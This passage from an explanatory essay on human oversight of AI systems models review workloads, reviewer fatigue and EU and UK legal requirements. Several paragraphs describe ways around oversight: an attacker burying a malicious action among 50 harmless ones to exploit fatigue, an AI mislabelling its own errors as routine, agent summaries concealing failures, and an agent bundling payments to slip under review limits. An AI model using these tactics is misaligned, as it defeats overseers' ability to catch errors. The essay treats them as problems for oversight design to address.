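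An agent can also leave a complete log of its actions, whereas a supervising doctor rarely has a full record of what a trainee did. Even when a log is too long for routine review, it helps an overseer investigate a fault and find other cases it affected. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing the agent's summaries with the log, to catch any that conceal a failure.

Some of these differences suggest that a person can supervise more agents and others suggest fewer, so we can infer little about the number from a ratio such as one to four.

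### One overseer, 400 files and unequal stakes

The earlier calculations treated every wrong denial as equally harmful. In this example, the insurance clinician's 400 files fall into three groups. An error causes 1,000 units of harm in each of 5 high-stakes files, such as requests for urgent cancer treatment, 50 units in each of 20 medium-stakes files, and 1 unit in each of the other 375. The clinician still has 360 minutes, the AI is wrong 2% of the time in every group, and the catch rate is always 80%.

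Let $N_j$ be the number of files in group $j$, $n_j$ the number that the clinician checks, and $C_j$ the cost of a missed error. With $p$ and $s$ again standing for the error rate and the catch rate, the expected loss is

$$p\sum_j C_j\,(N_j - s\,n_j).$$

If nobody checks anything, this is 0.02 × (5,000 + 1,000 + 375), or 127.5. Checking 60 random files at six minutes each reduces it only to 112.2. On more than four days in ten, the sample would include no high-stakes files.

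The clinician could instead spend 30 minutes on every high-stakes file and six on every medium-stakes file. This takes 270 minutes and leaves enough time to check 30 low-stakes files for three minutes each. The expected loss falls to about 31, although the clinician checks five fewer files than before.

| What the clinician checks | High | Medium | Low | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 375 | 127.5 |
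| 60 files at random | 0.75 on average | 3 on average | 56.25 on average | 112.2 |
| Files chosen by stakes | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 | 30 of 375 | 31.0 |
| Files chosen by stakes, with one high-stakes file misfiled as low | 4 of 5 | 20 of 20 | 40 of the 376 filed as low | 45.2 |

A small part of the improvement comes from spending less time on simple files. If the clinician used the same checking times for a random sample, they could check about 103 files, and the expected loss would be about 101.

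A minute spent on a high-stakes file prevents about 0.53 units of loss, four times as much as a minute on a medium-stakes file and 100 times as much as a minute on a low-stakes one. The 90 minutes spent on low-stakes files prevent only about half a unit. If a colleague used that time to give three of the high-stakes files a second, independent check, the expected loss would fall to about 22 units. But someone still has to sample the low-stakes files, or nobody would notice if the AI started making more mistakes there.

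The expected loss depends heavily on putting files in the right group. Suppose one high-stakes file ends up among the low-stakes ones. The clinician saves 30 minutes and uses them to check ten more low-stakes files, so the misfiled one has an 11% chance of being checked. The expected loss rises from 31 to 45, and 18 of the 45 comes from that file. Even 45 is optimistic, because it assumes a three-minute check works as well as the 30-minute one the file needed.

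The result could be far worse if the AI sorts its own work. A system that misreads a file may decide it wrongly and also label it as routine, so the error rate among misfiled files would be much higher than 2%. If the misfiled file had a 50% chance of being wrong, the expected loss would be about 484.

Reasonable people may also disagree about which cases are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, who each labelled the same 125 actions of a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these AI personas did.

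An insurer could reduce both problems by sorting files by facts that a program can look up, such as the type of treatment. The clinician could also scan the labels on all 376 files marked as low-stakes, which would take about an hour at ten seconds each. This would be a better use of the time than checking 20 of them in detail, if a glance is enough to notice a cancer treatment wrongly marked as low-stakes.

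### Reducing the amount of review

An overseer can save time by approving an agent's plan, as Claude Code's users do, instead of each command. Since the agent may depart from the plan, software should block any serious action the plan does not include. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. Ten related edits are easier to understand as a set, though an email to a customer should not be hidden among them.

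Another option is to refer fewer actions to a person. In Turan's simulation, a separate AI guard decides which actions to refer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until fatigue begins. After that, the catch rate drops by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard refers everything |
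|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, which Claude Code's testers seemed to show but the breast-screening experts did not. The table's results also depend heavily on the guard. Turan chose mostly difficult actions, and the guard could avoid missing dangerous ones only by referring nearly all the safe ones too.

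An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In the same simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the guard refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer approves the malicious one about 40% of the time. If it refers 26%, the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

An organisation can also limit how much work reaches its reviewers. Hiring more of them may not be enough, because if work grows by 30% a year, it doubles in 2.6 years, and doubling the reviewing staff postpones overload only by that long. *Flow-by-Flow*, which makes this argument, proposes plotting missed defects and later reversals against daily workload for each task, then setting the limit below the point where errors start to rise. Seeding the work with known errors would show whether reviewers later got worse.

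*Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that patent examiners, like the radiologists who read scans at double speed, do worse when they are rushed. After a promotion, examiners get less time per application. They then search less and approve more applications, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

The paper's estimate of how much a limit would help is much more speculative. The paper simulates an institution that limits how much each person can submit and makes unusually complex submissions wait longer. These rules postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening the reviewing staff. But the growth rates were assumed, and in most runs the advantage vanished if applicants learned to get around the complexity rule within about six years.

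*Flow-by-Flow* is mainly about patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much people send them. A company that runs its own agents can slow them down. The insurer falls between these two cases because it controls the AI but not how many patients need treatment. If the AI could issue only the 60 denials a day that one clinician can check, the other 340 patients would have to wait, and after 20 working days the backlog would reach 6,800 requests. To avoid this, the insurer would have to hire more clinicians or approve the requests it could not review.

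None of these measures helps much if the reviewer misses most errors. At a catch rate of 35%, the stakes-based plan would leave an expected loss of about 85 instead of 31. An organisation can use seeded errors to measure the catch rate, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer might misuse for performance reviews. An organisation can test agents in a similar way, for example by asking one to summarise a deleted file. A reliable agent would report that the file is missing.

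Making actions reversible can reduce losses more than checking them. Suppose the insurer lets doctors start treatment while it reconsiders a denial, and that this lowers the loss per error from 1,000 to 50 in three of the five high-stakes files. The expected loss without any checks falls from 127.5 to 70.5, a larger reduction than 60 random checks would achieve. If the clinician also chooses which files to check by their stakes, it falls to about 19. However, reversibility helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

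### What European and UK rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

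The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which seems to allow closer review of high-stakes files. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

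The only number in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider the requirement disproportionate. One of the two people may be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory recital in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The rule doesn't limit how many matches one person may check, so two overloaded people could still approve hundreds a day.

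*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could test compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A clinician with training, a stop button and 54 seconds per file might pass a checklist but would probably do badly in an experiment with seeded errors.

Technical standards may eventually settle this, because companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. But the standards bodies have missed two deadlines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

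Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts important decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine for Uber to such decisions.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is "solely" automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act does not set a minimum time or a maximum caseload, but a minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

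The same Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If a clinician could have opened a file but never did, the decision would not count as entirely automated under that test. The ordinary test presumably requires more than an unused opportunity.

Under the earlier law, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Reviewers also needed the authority to override the system and confidence that nobody would penalise them for it.

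If a British insurer used the clinician's system, decisions on the files that the clinician properly examined would probably count as human, and the hundreds of others as solely automated, even if the clinician's name was on them. Auditing the process or sampling decisions afterwards would not change this, because the test concerns how each decision was made. Because health data also have special protection, the insurer could automate significant decisions based on them only with the patient's explicit consent or on another narrow legal ground.

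UK organisations have more freedom to automate important decisions that use less sensitive data. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this intervention, which comes after the decision, from human involvement in making it. The right to intervention also creates reviewing work. If one in ten people affected by 340 automated decisions a day asked for a review, the 34 reviews would take more than three hours at six minutes each.

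It is still unclear how strictly the ICO will interpret "meaningful". Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was a draft in March, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful involvement inconsistently. The ICO has also asked for evidence on AI agents, including their logging and security, to help it write a statutory code (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

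Some American rules are stricter about which items must be checked. California's bar tells lawyers to review all of an agent's outputs, and the Medicare pilot requires a clinician to review every denial. The stakes-based plan would therefore break the pilot's rule, even though it prevents far more harm than a random sample of the same files.

### Should there be a fixed number?

A fixed limit is easy to enforce because an inspector can count how many files a clinician approved in a day. Courts, by contrast, have ruled on "meaningful" review mostly in extreme cases, such as a lawyer who spent four seconds on a lawsuit. A fixed limit also protects reviewers, since a junior clinician who refuses the 61st file can point to the rule without persuading a manager that the extra work would lead to mistakes.

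A limit can help even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, as the limit of 100 cervical smears a day was. Without one, reviewers face constant pressure to approve more work, and the resulting errors may stay hidden for months.

But a company can meet a numerical limit without reducing how much the overseer has to check. If an overseer may approve only 60 outputs a day, an agent could combine ten payments into one output. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that after the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, patent applicants similarly filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Numerical limits can also be challenged in court. The US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after such a challenge.

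A fixed ratio can also become outdated as AI systems and reviewing tools change. The 200-slide limit for machine-assisted smear screening turned out to be too high for the people using the machines. Conversely, a limit designed for an AI that is wrong 2% of the time could waste a lot of reviewers' time if applied to an AI that is wrong 0.02% of the time.

The biggest problem with a single ratio is that it counts every output equally. In the stakes-based example, doubling the number of low-stakes files to 750 would raise the expected loss by only 7.5. Doubling the high-stakes files from five to ten would raise the loss by about 28, partly because the clinician would have time for only half of the medium-stakes files.

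It would make more sense to limit the number of high-stakes files. If each takes 30 minutes to check, an overseer with six hours can check at most 12 a day, and fewer if they have other files to review. The rest could be overseen mainly through process-level supervision and random samples where the law allows it. Someone other than the AI's operator should audit how the files are sorted, because an insurer could otherwise meet the limit by relabelling difficult cases as routine.

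An organisation could limit AI review work the way the cervical screening rules do, with personal limits below an absolute maximum. To set those limits, it could give reviewers files seeded with known errors and vary both the time per file and the number of files per day. This would show whether a high-stakes file needs 30 minutes and how many files a person can check in a day before they start missing more errors. Turan proposes a human study of the daily number. Until there are results, an organisation could start with a low limit and raise it only while its reviewers keep finding the seeded errors.
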